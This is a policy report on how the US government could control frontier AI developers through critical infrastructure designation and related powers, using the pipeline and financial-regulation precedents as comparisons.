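# Critical infrastructure designation and state control over AI developers

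## How a state can control a company it does not own

A government can control a private company without owning it. It can require the company to file reports, get official approval before a sale, or fill the army's orders first, and in an emergency it can take over the company's equipment. Critical infrastructure designation is, or at least appears to be, one legal route to this kind of control. It officially classifies a sector, company or asset as something whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health. Electricity grids, water systems and banks are typical examples. Lobbyists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems should also be designated, and about which existing powers would already let a state steer those companies. Most of the companies are American, so American law matters most, but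 Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have comparable laws, some of which go further.

### What a frontier developer depends on

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Among American companies, the term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. To train a model, a company runs enormous amounts of data through a program that adjusts its own internal numbers until its answers improve. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

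Training and running AI models takes chips, data centres and electricity. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, compares AI developers with heavy industry because they now control land, buildings, grid capacity, gas turbines and computing power. Developers also need researchers who know how to train such models, who are scarce and can resign, and capital from investors, some of them abroad.

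Developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, buy chips from a handful of suppliers and sign large contracts for power. A government can therefore influence a developer without dealing with it, by acting on the chip supplier, the cloud company, the power company or the foreign investor.

### Five degrees of control

Most state powers over companies fall into five degrees, according to what they let officials do. The first is information, which lets the state demand reports, as when a bank has to tell the tax office how much interest it paid each customer. Permission lets the state block an act or set conditions on it. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Direction lets the state order a specific act, as when a fire inspector tells a restaurant to put in a second exit. Under possession, the state runs the asset itself. When a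 bank fails, the deposit insurer may take it over and keep the branches open until it finds a buyer. The last degree is ownership, as with a city that owns its waterworks, appoints the managers and bears the losses.

The scale ranks how far officials intervene in a business, not how much the intervention harms it. Refusing a licence can close a company, while an order to fix a fire exit takes an afternoon to carry out. Ownership does not always bring the most control, since a government with a small non-voting stake may have less say than a regulator with no stake.

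### Four families of legal power

Four families of law supply most of these powers, and each has its own trigger.

Governments designate a system as critical infrastructure when they find that losing it would do serious harm. The American definition covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. US officials have sorted the country's infrastructure into 16 sectors on that basis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the American system relies mostly on voluntary cooperation, and owners remain responsible for judging and reducing risks to their assets. On the scale of control, American designation by itself barely gives the state power to obtain information. In some other countries, designation lets the state direct companies, and a few governments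 also have step-in powers, which let officials enter a company's systems and act on them.

Defence production laws let a state direct companies to supply goods it needs. The main US statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the president can use to promote the "national defense", a phrase that Congress has widened many times since the Korean War. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* cites official guidance that the Act's ordering powers can be used against cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters as well as terrorism. During the Covid-19 pandemic, two federal agencies required companies to make face masks and ventilators on a government timetable. According to the memorandum, even in that severe emergency officials used the power in its traditional way, to speed up production, and never to hold an industry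 back. The Act also lets the government demand information. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, used it to make developers of powerful models report on their training and safety tests.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review a foreign buyer's purchase of an American company, or of a stake in one, for security risks and recommend that the president block or unwind it. This lets the government exert control by granting or refusing permission for a deal. Presidents rarely block deals. The Institute for Law & AI counted six blocks between 2012 and 2024, all against Chinese investors, and three of them involved chips or chipmaking machines. The government has most of its leverage earlier, when companies accept conditions to get a deal approved. The committee has nothing to review if a company takes no foreign money and has no foreign buyer.

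Emergency powers require a declaration. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares an emergency but does not define one, so the decision is left largely to the president's judgment. Presidents then most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which was the sole or main authority in 65 of 71 emergencies, according to a count cited by the Institute for Law & AI. It lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions in which a foreign country or person has a part, provided the threat comes at least substantially from abroad. This is mostly a power to allow or block transactions, with some power to demand information.

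A much older provision, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, goes further. In a war or national emergency, it allows the president to close or take control of radio stations and of devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress had transmitters in mind, but the literal wording might cover most computers and data centres, and using it on them would amount to taking possession. The Institute for Law & AI thinks such a use is unlikely, and nobody knows whether a court would accept it.

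Some means of control fall outside the four families. A government that is a large customer can write conditions into its contracts, and one that licenses exports can refuse a licence. US officials used both kinds of pressure on Anthropic in 2026.

### Labels and powers

Designating a company as critical infrastructure gives officials control over it only where a statute attaches a power to the designation. Of the four families, this one is the easiest to misread, because the name suggests that the status is itself a power.

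The American definition of critical infrastructure comes from a section of the U.S. Code titled *Critical infrastructures protection*. The section sets a national policy of protecting infrastructure through public-private partnership. It also establishes a centre to build computer models of infrastructure and authorizes $20 million for the centre's work in 2002. It does not allow officials to order owners to do anything.

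Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, designated election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017. Many state and local election officials opposed the move because they feared federal control, but Johnson said it did not mean "a federal takeover, regulation, oversight or intrusion". State and local governments went on running elections as before, and election systems became a priority in the federal infrastructure protection plan.

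Pipelines also counted as critical infrastructure, but Congress had separately given the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) the power to regulate their operators. For years the agency did not use this power and worked with the industry on voluntary standards. In 2021, after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, the TSA used its statutory power to issue binding directives, although the pipelines' status as critical infrastructure had not changed.

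Lawmakers often borrow the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure when they write new statutes, so a designation that brings no duties today can help decide who bears them later. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of risk plans that public and private bodies in each of the 16 sectors wrote under a voluntary scheme. Nearly a decade later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates federal work on infrastructure, drafted a rule requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and it used those plans to help decide which companies the rule should cover.

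*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group wants the US government to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency, so that developers could use federal security services and tools. The sector would include frontier models, data centres and AI-specific hardware, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Industry groups want the designation too. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported that their lobbyists hope it will bring money and make it easier to exchange information with law enforcement, including information about US citizens. Their interest suggests that they expect the designation to bring more help than orders from the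 government.

### A gradual build-up or a single project

Control that comes from many separate statutes may also arrive piece by piece. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) uses this as its model of how the US government would come to control AI developers. It defines total nationalization as the full transfer of a company or industry to public ownership and control. In soft nationalization, the government adds many smaller levers as security worries grow, and these give it the control it wants while the companies stay private.

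Cheng and Katzke begin with the private American developers, which lead the field in a technology that will affect the balance of power between countries. The US government is committed to keeping its military and technological superiority, so it will want more say over those developers as their models improve. Cheng and Katzke give three reasons why it would stop short of taking the companies over. First, policymakers tend to credit private competition for the American lead and would hesitate to remove it. Second, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over a trillion dollars when the paper was written, and their AI laboratories were hard to separate from the rest of the business. The third and main reason is that a combination of lesser powers would probably meet the government's security needs with far less trouble, since officials who can already monitor, block and order what matters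 to them would gain little from owning the company.

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of levers and arrange each from mild to severe. For model development, the levers run from mandatory reports on large training runs, through government approval of each run and licences for developers, to an outright ban. For compute, they run from a register of chips to state ownership of the main clusters. Cheng and Katzke keep total nationalization as a last resort. In one of their scenarios, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses, and the government buys the whole company and takes over its staff.

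By June 2026, the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* had set out the same idea in three stages: visibility, conditional permission, and what it called operational integration, which includes classified development work and priority government access to hardware and power. These correspond roughly to information, permission and direction. The article judged that soft nationalization had already begun, citing among other evidence a 2026 executive order that rejected licensing but opened a voluntary 30-day route for developers to show the government new models before release. It argued that four things could push officials further: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run they learn of too late, military dependence on the models, or a Chinese breakthrough.

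Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something much more sudden. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would find trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. His main reason is security. He thinks a private company probably cannot keep its model weights from a foreign intelligence service that wants them badly enough, and that officials will act once they realize this. The idea has supporters in Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

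Aschenbrenner relies on history to argue that the government will move suddenly. In early March 2020 American officials were still playing down Covid-19, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved sums worth more than a tenth of national output. Similarly, a British report concluded in March 1941 that an atomic bomb was inevitable, but the responsible American committee ignored it for months before the full-scale effort began that December. These cases are good evidence that a slow government can start acting quickly, but weaker evidence that AI will provoke such a response, since a pandemic and a world war were unmistakable emergencies.

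The two forecasts are closer on ownership than their labels suggest. Aschenbrenner says that his project need not be literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the developers. He differs from Cheng and Katzke on how quickly state control will grow and whether several competing companies will survive. Much of this depends on how frightened officials become. Lawsuits, compensation and angry shareholders are ordinarily serious obstacles, but they would matter much less to a government that believed it faced a new atomic bomb. A gradualist can reply that alarm takes years to spread through a bureaucracy, and that officials will try their smaller powers in the meantime.

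Events up to the end of 2026 cannot show which forecast is right, because both begin with more reporting, more testing and closer contact between developers and security agencies. The difference between them would show if the government pressed rival developers to merge or moved their researchers to one guarded site.

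## What the critical infrastructure label does in American law

If the federal government gains control over AI developers gradually, designating AI as critical infrastructure could be one of the early steps. An advocacy group and industry lobbyists want the designation, and two former officials who see problems with the plan still expect it to happen in some form. How much the designation would change depends on a definition from 2001, a presidential list of sectors and a few programmes that use the list.

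### The definition and the 16 sectors

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The definition, now at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Because it includes virtual assets, both a dam and a file of model weights could qualify.

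Officials who apply the definition have to ask what would happen if the asset stopped working. The test doesn't cover harm the asset might do while working properly, which is the main worry about a model that could help someone make a virus or break into a bank. The definition therefore supports the case for protecting AI developers from attackers much better than the case for protecting the public from their models.

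Officials have never found it easy to decide which assets count as critical. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national database that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built from state nominations grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations one by one. Congress then ordered a shorter, classified list, which held 1,404 assets in May 2021, but CISA told government auditors that this list was also of little use. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that the framework is unfit for regulating AI because nearly anything can count as critical under it.

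The definition names no sectors, but presidents have named them in directives. The 16 sectors on the current list are chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare and public health, information technology, nuclear reactors and materials, transport, and water. AI is not listed separately, although some AI companies and most data centres could plausibly come under information technology or communications.

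### How a sector gets onto the list

In the defence authorization act for 2021, Congress ordered work on how the government should decide what counts as a sector, and CISA proposed a four-part test. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by Americans for Responsible Innovation that calls for an AI sector, sets out the test. The candidate must be a collection of assets, systems or networks that provide a common function. Disrupting it must have debilitating effects of the kind described in the 2001 definition. Existing regulators and policies must be leaving sector-wide risks poorly managed, and the sector must stand to benefit from the coordination that designation brings. CISA offered the test as an aid to decisions, so a president could presumably refuse a candidate that met all four parts.

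The president decides by memorandum which sectors count as critical infrastructure. The current memorandum is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), usually called NSM-22. Under it, CISA assesses the existing designations and the secretary of homeland security recommends changes to the president. According to CISA's web page on the memorandum, which has the same title, 30 departments and agencies reviewed the 16 sectors, considered new ones and sent the White House an agreed list in late 2023. President Biden then signed the memorandum without adding a sector.

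The president also picks a sector risk management agency, the federal agency that leads work with the sector. This choice may matter more to a company than the label. The agency is the company's everyday contact in government. It assesses risks across the sector, passes on intelligence, offers technical help and sometimes leads the response to an incident. It can recommend protective measures but cannot order them unless it is also the sector's regulator.

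### NSM-22 after the 2025 review

Biden's officials meant NSM-22 to move the system somewhat beyond voluntary cooperation. The memorandum made minimum security requirements a primary federal responsibility and called on agencies to use grants, loans and purchasing to require or encourage compliance. But a memorandum can only direct how agencies use the powers they already have.

President Trump wanted states, local governments and individuals to do more of the work. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), signed on 18 March, gave the national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September, to review all critical infrastructure policies and recommend which to revise, rescind or replace. It named NSM-22 among the policies for review but did not revoke it. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that the documents the order called for were still not available, and no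 public replacement for NSM-22 seems to have appeared since.

NSM-22 is therefore probably still in force, though presidents do not have to publish national security memoranda, so it could have been revoked without public notice. The administration has stopped following parts of it, as its treatment of the sector councils shows. Whether or not NSM-22 is in force, a president could create an AI sector by issuing a new memorandum, without a vote in Congress.

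### What a company gets and what it owes

The critical infrastructure label mostly brings companies help. Johnson's article for the news site CyberScoop lists incident response, services to keep operations going, security software, access to federal monitoring systems and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. Companies can decline all of this, so none of it counts as state control.

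The quality of the help also depends on the agency that provides it. CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs. But Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that the agency was about to start hiring again.

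Under NSM-22, CISA identifies "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could spread harm across the country, and agencies use the list to set their priorities. Being on the list does not give the government power over a company, but it may draw more attention from regulators, because those priorities include "adequate risk management requirements" as well as assistance.

At the first degree of control, information, the label's only consequence is a duty to report cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The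 rule was still pending there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

AI developers may come under this duty even without an AI sector. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. A company would have to report if it does significant business in one of the 16 sectors and exceeds a size threshold. Some smaller companies would also have to report, for example if they supply certain information technology to the federal government. Companies would decide for themselves which sector fits them best, and they would not need to own anything that meets the 2001 definition. A large developer that sells to federal agencies would probably have to report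 as an information technology company, and a separate AI sector would mainly make that harder to dispute. The final rule may be narrower, since many commenters asked CISA for that.

Other laws also use the label, with different consequences. Hackers who disrupt critical infrastructure can face longer sentences. In March 2020 CISA published advisory guidelines on which workers were essential during the pandemic, and some states wrote them into their closure orders, which gave them legal force there. Business leaders cited the guidelines to justify staying open, while some labour groups objected. The Defense Production Act and the law on foreign investment use the phrase too.

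Designation alone does not let an official approve or stop a training run, inspect model weights, hold back a release, enter a company's network or take shares in it. For electricity, Congress passed a separate statute that lets the secretary of energy order operators of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures during a declared grid emergency. The secretary decides which systems count as critical. No equivalent statute covers AI developers, so a president who designated an AI sector would not gain that power over them.

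### ANCHOR-CI and who sits on the councils

For almost two decades, companies in each sector dealt with the government through coordinating councils under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Federal law normally requires officials who take group advice from outsiders to announce the meetings, keep public records and balance the membership. Congress let the Department of Homeland Security exempt its infrastructure committees from these rules so that companies could discuss weaknesses in their systems privately. In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, ended CIPAC with little explanation. The oil and gas industry then stopped sharing the findings of its cyber working group with the government until legal protection returned.

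On 1 July 2026 DHS set up a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It will run for two years, and DHS can renew it any number of times. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, describes councils for single sectors, cross-sector problems, industries that span several sectors, and regions. The councils only give advice, and companies join by choice. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a commentary by a former CISA employee, suggests AI threats as a subject for a cross-sector council. CISA could form one without waiting for AI to become its own sector.

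The new system gives the government much more say over membership. Industries used to choose their own representatives. Now a sector's lead agency can recommend people, but CISA's director approves them and can remove them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) argues that this is an advantage because CISA could bring the right companies together quickly instead of waiting for an industry to agree. It also urges CISA to publish its eligibility rules and explain its choices.

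On the scale of control, this counts as permission, but only over a seat on a council, and a company that loses its seat can keep operating. Losing the seat could still hurt a developer in a dispute with the administration, because its rivals might hear about new threats first and shape the government's advice on AI security without it.

FDD writes that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it leaves out the liability protections that had let companies share information without worrying about regulators. They are probably describing different protections. The exemption from the advisory committee rules carries over, so meetings can stay private, although the public can still request records under the Freedom of Information Act. The missing protections concern what may happen to a company after it admits to a problem. Errol Weiss, the chief security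 officer of the health sector's information-sharing centre, said that legal exposure often prevents companies from sharing information about sensitive incidents. A developer that suspected someone had copied its weights would have the same reason to keep quiet, especially since the councils bring companies together with law enforcement and intelligence officials.

### The proposal for an AI sector

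Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for designation because so much else now depends on AI. A handful of companies build the models that banks, hospitals and government agencies use, so a flaw or a successful attack on one model could spread to everything built on it. Attackers can also poison training data, steal weights, or copy a model's abilities by querying it many times. The group cites Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 as evidence that hostile states already see this infrastructure as a target. It argues that developers have good commercial reasons to protect themselves, but that no company can defend the whole system against a foreign state.

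The proposed sector would cover every organisation, facility and technology whose main purpose is developing, training, deploying or operating AI systems. It would include models, data centres, the design and manufacture of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. Power and communications equipment would stay in separate sectors unless it was built specifically for AI, such as a generating plant on a data centre campus.

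The group wants the president to create the sector by national security memorandum and make it subject to CIRCIA's reporting requirements. The group also expects seven further effects.

| Effect in the proposal | Control it would add |
|---|---|
| AI gets its own sector risk management agency | None by itself |
| The national risk management plan, which the government writes every two years, covers AI | None |
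| The agency works with companies and other agencies on security standards | None while the standards are voluntary |
| AI companies meet with operators in the sectors that depend on them | None |
| Officials identify systemically important AI companies | None directly, but regulators may pay them more attention |
| Intelligence agencies assess risks to the sector and share findings with companies | None; the information goes to the companies |
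| The agency coordinates powers such as the Defense Production Act, along with financing and faster permits | Direction, which the Act already allows |

The last effect has the most to do with state control. The group mentions the Defense Production Act as a way to secure supplies and speed up construction, which would mostly please the industry. A president could use the Act for these purposes today, without a designation. But a designation would make one agency responsible for considering when to use the Act on AI, and officials could cite the formal finding that AI is vital when defending an order. An agency that began by helping developers get electrical transformers and chips would be well placed to advise a president who wanted something from the developers in return.

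The report's other recommendations to Congress would create more state control than the designation would. They include a CISA task force that would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards. Those standards would let the state direct companies, much as the TSA can direct pipeline operators.

### Space, the bioeconomy and elections

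NSM-22 left out two other candidate sectors, space and the bioeconomy (the part of the economy that uses biotechnology). In 2023 a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission on cyber strategy had recommended a space sector, partly because adversaries had already attacked space systems and other sectors relied on them. CISA had also proposed evaluating both candidates. Senior officials said that space was already part of so "many different sectors" that a separate one did not "make sense", and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

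Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI would qualify for designation where space and the bioeconomy did not. It says the defence department and the communications regulator already oversaw space, whereas no existing agency has authority over AI's risks on the scale needed. AI also poses some risks that no other sector faces, such as the theft of model weights. The argument works fairly well against the bioeconomy precedent but poorly against the space one. Officials said they rejected space because it ran through many sectors, and the group's main argument for designating AI is that it runs through nearly all of them.

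In 2017, Jeh Johnson designated election systems as critical infrastructure by making them a subsector of government facilities, which kept the number of sectors at 16. No federal takeover followed. Making AI a subsector of information technology would be a comparable step and would avoid some of the argument over whether AI is a sector.

The election case also suggests a risk in relying on federal help. CISA worked closely with the states on election security, and its director at the time, Chris Krebs, vouched for the 2020 vote. Axios reports, citing an unnamed source, that President Trump still associates the agency with Krebs's claims about that election, and that his frustration over them led to the cuts in its staff and funding. AI developers with CISA as their lead agency would also risk having the agency that helps them become a political target.

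### Doubts inside the government

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security who worked on infrastructure risk, told CyberScoop that choosing a lead agency for AI would start a turf war. Everyone in government has to agree on the lead, and he had seen the effort to create a space sector stall on the same problem. The Departments of Commerce and the Treasury already have prominent roles in AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers CISA because it already leads eight sectors and has experience with problems that span several of them. Hayden still thinks the government will eventually cover frontier models, through a new sector or an existing one. He also said that ANCHOR-CI lets the CISA director add individual companies to existing sectors, which would be much easier than issuing a new presidential memorandum.

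Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators to receive the designation eventually. But he said that telling AI to work like the other 16 sectors would not settle much, because those sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has a more basic objection. He wants to move away from labelling whole industries and concentrate on the systems that adversaries are most likely to attack, which he calls "crown jewels". According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he told a conference in Maryland that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", and gave communications infrastructure and data centres as examples. He described AI itself as something generated from that infrastructure. CyberScoop reported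 that he said at another event that CISA would be more specific with operators about which assets they most need to protect.

If CISA follows this approach, it will focus on data centres, substations and cables, and will deal with the companies that train models mainly as owners or tenants of buildings. That would leave out much of what Americans for Responsible Innovation is worried about, since an attacker can steal weights or poison training data without damaging any building. Andersen does not have to take this approach, because the 2001 definition includes virtual assets. In February 2026 CyberScoop reported that Andersen had also discussed plans for an AI information-sharing centre, which needed no designation.

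### The charge that the label would help police watch critics

Other critics of the label worry about civil liberties. Boguslaw's unnamed sources told him that it would mainly serve to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI. The American Prospect links the campaign to an Anthropic job advertisement for someone to track threats to the company, which lists "activism" alongside terrorism and crime. The magazine presents the campaign and the advertisement as signs that the industry is moving closer to the security agencies.

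Police already monitor some critics of AI, even though AI is not a designated critical infrastructure sector. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts opposing AI data centres. The FBI, DHS and local intelligence-sharing centres have warned of "anti-tech violent extremism" in memos, according to Android Authority's summary of a *Wired* report. At least one of these intelligence-sharing centres listed photographing a data centre as suspicious activity.

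These cases support the critics' fear of surveillance but weaken the claim that designation would be the main cause of it. The 2001 definition and NSM-22 give police no new power to monitor anyone. Designation could still make sharing information easier by giving AI companies a regular federal contact and a formal reason to report threats. Some of this sharing could happen in closed ANCHOR-CI meetings, where protesters would not be represented. They might learn what a company had said about them only through a records request.

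## How voluntary oversight became binding for pipelines and finance

Designation as critical infrastructure gives American officials no power to issue orders, but pipeline operators and some large financial companies have ended up taking orders anyway. In each industry, the government relied on companies to cooperate until a disaster ended that arrangement.

### Twenty days from the attack to the first order

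Before 2021, the TSA did not track which pipeline companies followed its voluntary cybersecurity guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). TSA staff visited about 21 pipeline companies a year to go through 150 questions on security planning, but the companies took part by choice.

During the May 2021 ransomware attack, Colonial shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline, which supplied about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. The attack became public on 7 May, and the TSA issued its first binding directive on 27 May.

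TSA's directive *Enhancing Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021) mostly required operators to provide information. They had seven days to name a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, and they had to report any incident to CISA within 12 hours. Within 30 days they also had to compare their practices with TSA's voluntary 2018 guidelines and report any gaps, with a timetable for closing them. Companies could submit comments, but this did not delay the deadlines.

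The second directive, in July, required companies to put specific protections against ransomware in place, write a recovery plan and review the design of their networks, according to TSA (2021). The agency kept most of the text secret for security reasons.

The TSA could move this fast because of a power Congress gave it in the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under 49 U.S.C. 114(l), if the TSA's administrator finds that transport security requires an immediate directive, the agency can issue one without public notice and comment, cost-benefit analysis or the homeland security secretary's approval. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board ratifies it. Most of the board's members are cabinet members or their deputies, so the review stays within the executive branch. The TSA had long used this power on airlines and airports, but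 not to order pipeline companies to secure their computers.

The agency also knew which companies to send the orders to, because a 2007 law had required it to review the security plans of the 100 most critical pipeline operators and inspect their critical facilities. The country has more than 2,200 operators, but the top 100 carry 85 percent of the oil and gas moved by pipeline, according to TSA (2026).

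### What the companies changed

The American Gas Association (AGA), which represents gas utilities, supported regulation in principle. Denbow (2024), testifying to Congress for the association, said that its board had passed a resolution in 2021 in favour of "reasonable cybersecurity regulations". Operators complained that the July directive prescribed particular measures that did not always suit their equipment. Railways, which received their own directives later that year, called them unnecessary. A railway association official told a House committee that the TSA had not replied to a detailed proposal the industry sent it that summer.

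In May 2022 the TSA extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 12 to 24 hours, and in July it announced a revised directive that set security outcomes and let companies choose how to reach them (TSA 2022). Each operator now writes its own plan, but the TSA must approve the plan and any later changes, and inspectors check the company against the approved version.

Between 2021 and 2023, operators often had to rewrite and resubmit their plans because they did not understand how much detail the TSA wanted. All 100 operators now have approved plans. The agency estimates that keeping up the paperwork takes each company 800 hours a year and costs about $75,000, which is small for firms of this size. That figure excludes the cost of the security measures themselves.

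The TSA has kept its emergency directives in force long after the emergency, renewing them roughly every year, sometimes with changes. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule for 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. AGA (2025) still objected to the proposal, saying that some requirements were inapplicable or unattainable. By June 2026 the TSA had not finished the rule, and the Trump administration had told agencies to cut regulation. Pipeline companies are still regulated under a power that Congress meant for urgent cases.

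The TSA used an existing power to act in less than three weeks, whereas Congress passed a new statute, CIRCIA, whose reporting duty was still not in force more than four years later.

### How the Financial Stability Oversight Council designates companies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission ran a voluntary programme under which it supervised the five largest American investment banks as whole groups. The commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008. By then Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to be bought, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Cox said the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

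Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and most of its ten voting members run financial regulators. The Council can designate a non-bank financial company, such as an insurer, if its financial distress or the nature of its business could threaten the country's financial stability. This takes two-thirds of the votes, including the Treasury secretary's. The company can ask for a hearing beforehand and sue afterwards.

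The Federal Reserve supervises a designated company, sets stricter requirements for its capital and cash, runs stress tests on it and makes it plan for its own orderly failure. If the Federal Reserve finds that the company poses a "grave threat" to financial stability, and two-thirds of the Council agree, the Federal Reserve can restrict the company's mergers and products, make it end some activities and, as a last resort, force it to sell assets.

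The Council can also designate financial market utilities, the systems through which financial institutions settle payments and trades. It designated eight in July 2012, including the operator of CHIPS, a network for large dollar payments. These utilities must meet risk standards and accept yearly examinations. They must also tell their regulator in advance about any change that could materially affect their risks, and the regulator can object. A similar rule for AI developers would probably require notice before a major release and allow an official to stop it.

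The Council designated three non-banks in 2013, the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital, and added MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in December 2014. It withdrew GE Capital's designation in June 2016 because the company had cut its assets by more than half. Nobody had ordered GE Capital to sell, but the prospect of permanent supervision made a smaller company more attractive to its owners.

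### MetLife's victory in court

MetLife sued instead, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded its designation. She accepted that MetLife was eligible for designation but found the Council's decision arbitrary for two main reasons.

The judge found that the Council had broken with its own published guidance, which said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress and then how that distress would affect others. For MetLife, the Council assumed the distress and assessed only the consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach. The judge also found that the Council had not properly shown how large the resulting losses would be or how they would destabilize markets.

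The other reason was that the Council had refused to consider the cost of regulation. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Council to consider any other "risk-related factors" that it thinks appropriate, and MetLife had argued that the expense of supervision could itself weaken the company. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that faulted the agency for ignoring cost under similarly open wording.

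The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018. By October of that year the Council had also released AIG and Prudential, leaving no non-banks on its list. In 2019 it promised to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress before any new designation, and in 2023, under President Biden, it withdrew both promises.

The ruling left the Council's power intact, and a better-argued designation might have survived. Still, the case shows that a company can fight an official finding about itself much more easily than an emergency directive to a whole industry. The Council had to explain why MetLife in particular was dangerous, and the company could challenge each step of that explanation.

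### The request to designate cloud companies

In August 2019, U.S. Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez asked the Council to consider designating Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as systemically important financial market utilities. A hacker had just taken data on about 100 million Americans from Amazon servers used by the bank Capital One. Porter and Velázquez argued that so many banks now depended on these three companies that a failure at one could spread through the financial system.

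No designation followed. The legal category fit poorly because the Dodd-Frank Act defines a financial market utility as an operator of a system for transferring, clearing or settling transactions among financial institutions, whereas a cloud company rents out the computers on which such a system may run. In 2023 the Treasury raised the same worry about dependence on a few providers in a report on banks' use of the cloud, and regulators set up a group to coordinate their work on the issue.

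### A shock, an old power and a list

Pipeline oversight became binding quickly because a shock made inaction embarrassing, a statute already allowed orders, and officials already had a list of the companies that mattered. Finance fits this pattern only in part. The shock was far larger, but Congress still had to write the statute, which it passed nearly two years after Lehman Brothers failed. Regulators already knew the main payment systems, so that list was easy to draw up. For other non-banks, the Financial Stability Oversight Council had to build its case company by company, and it lost in court over one of these designations.

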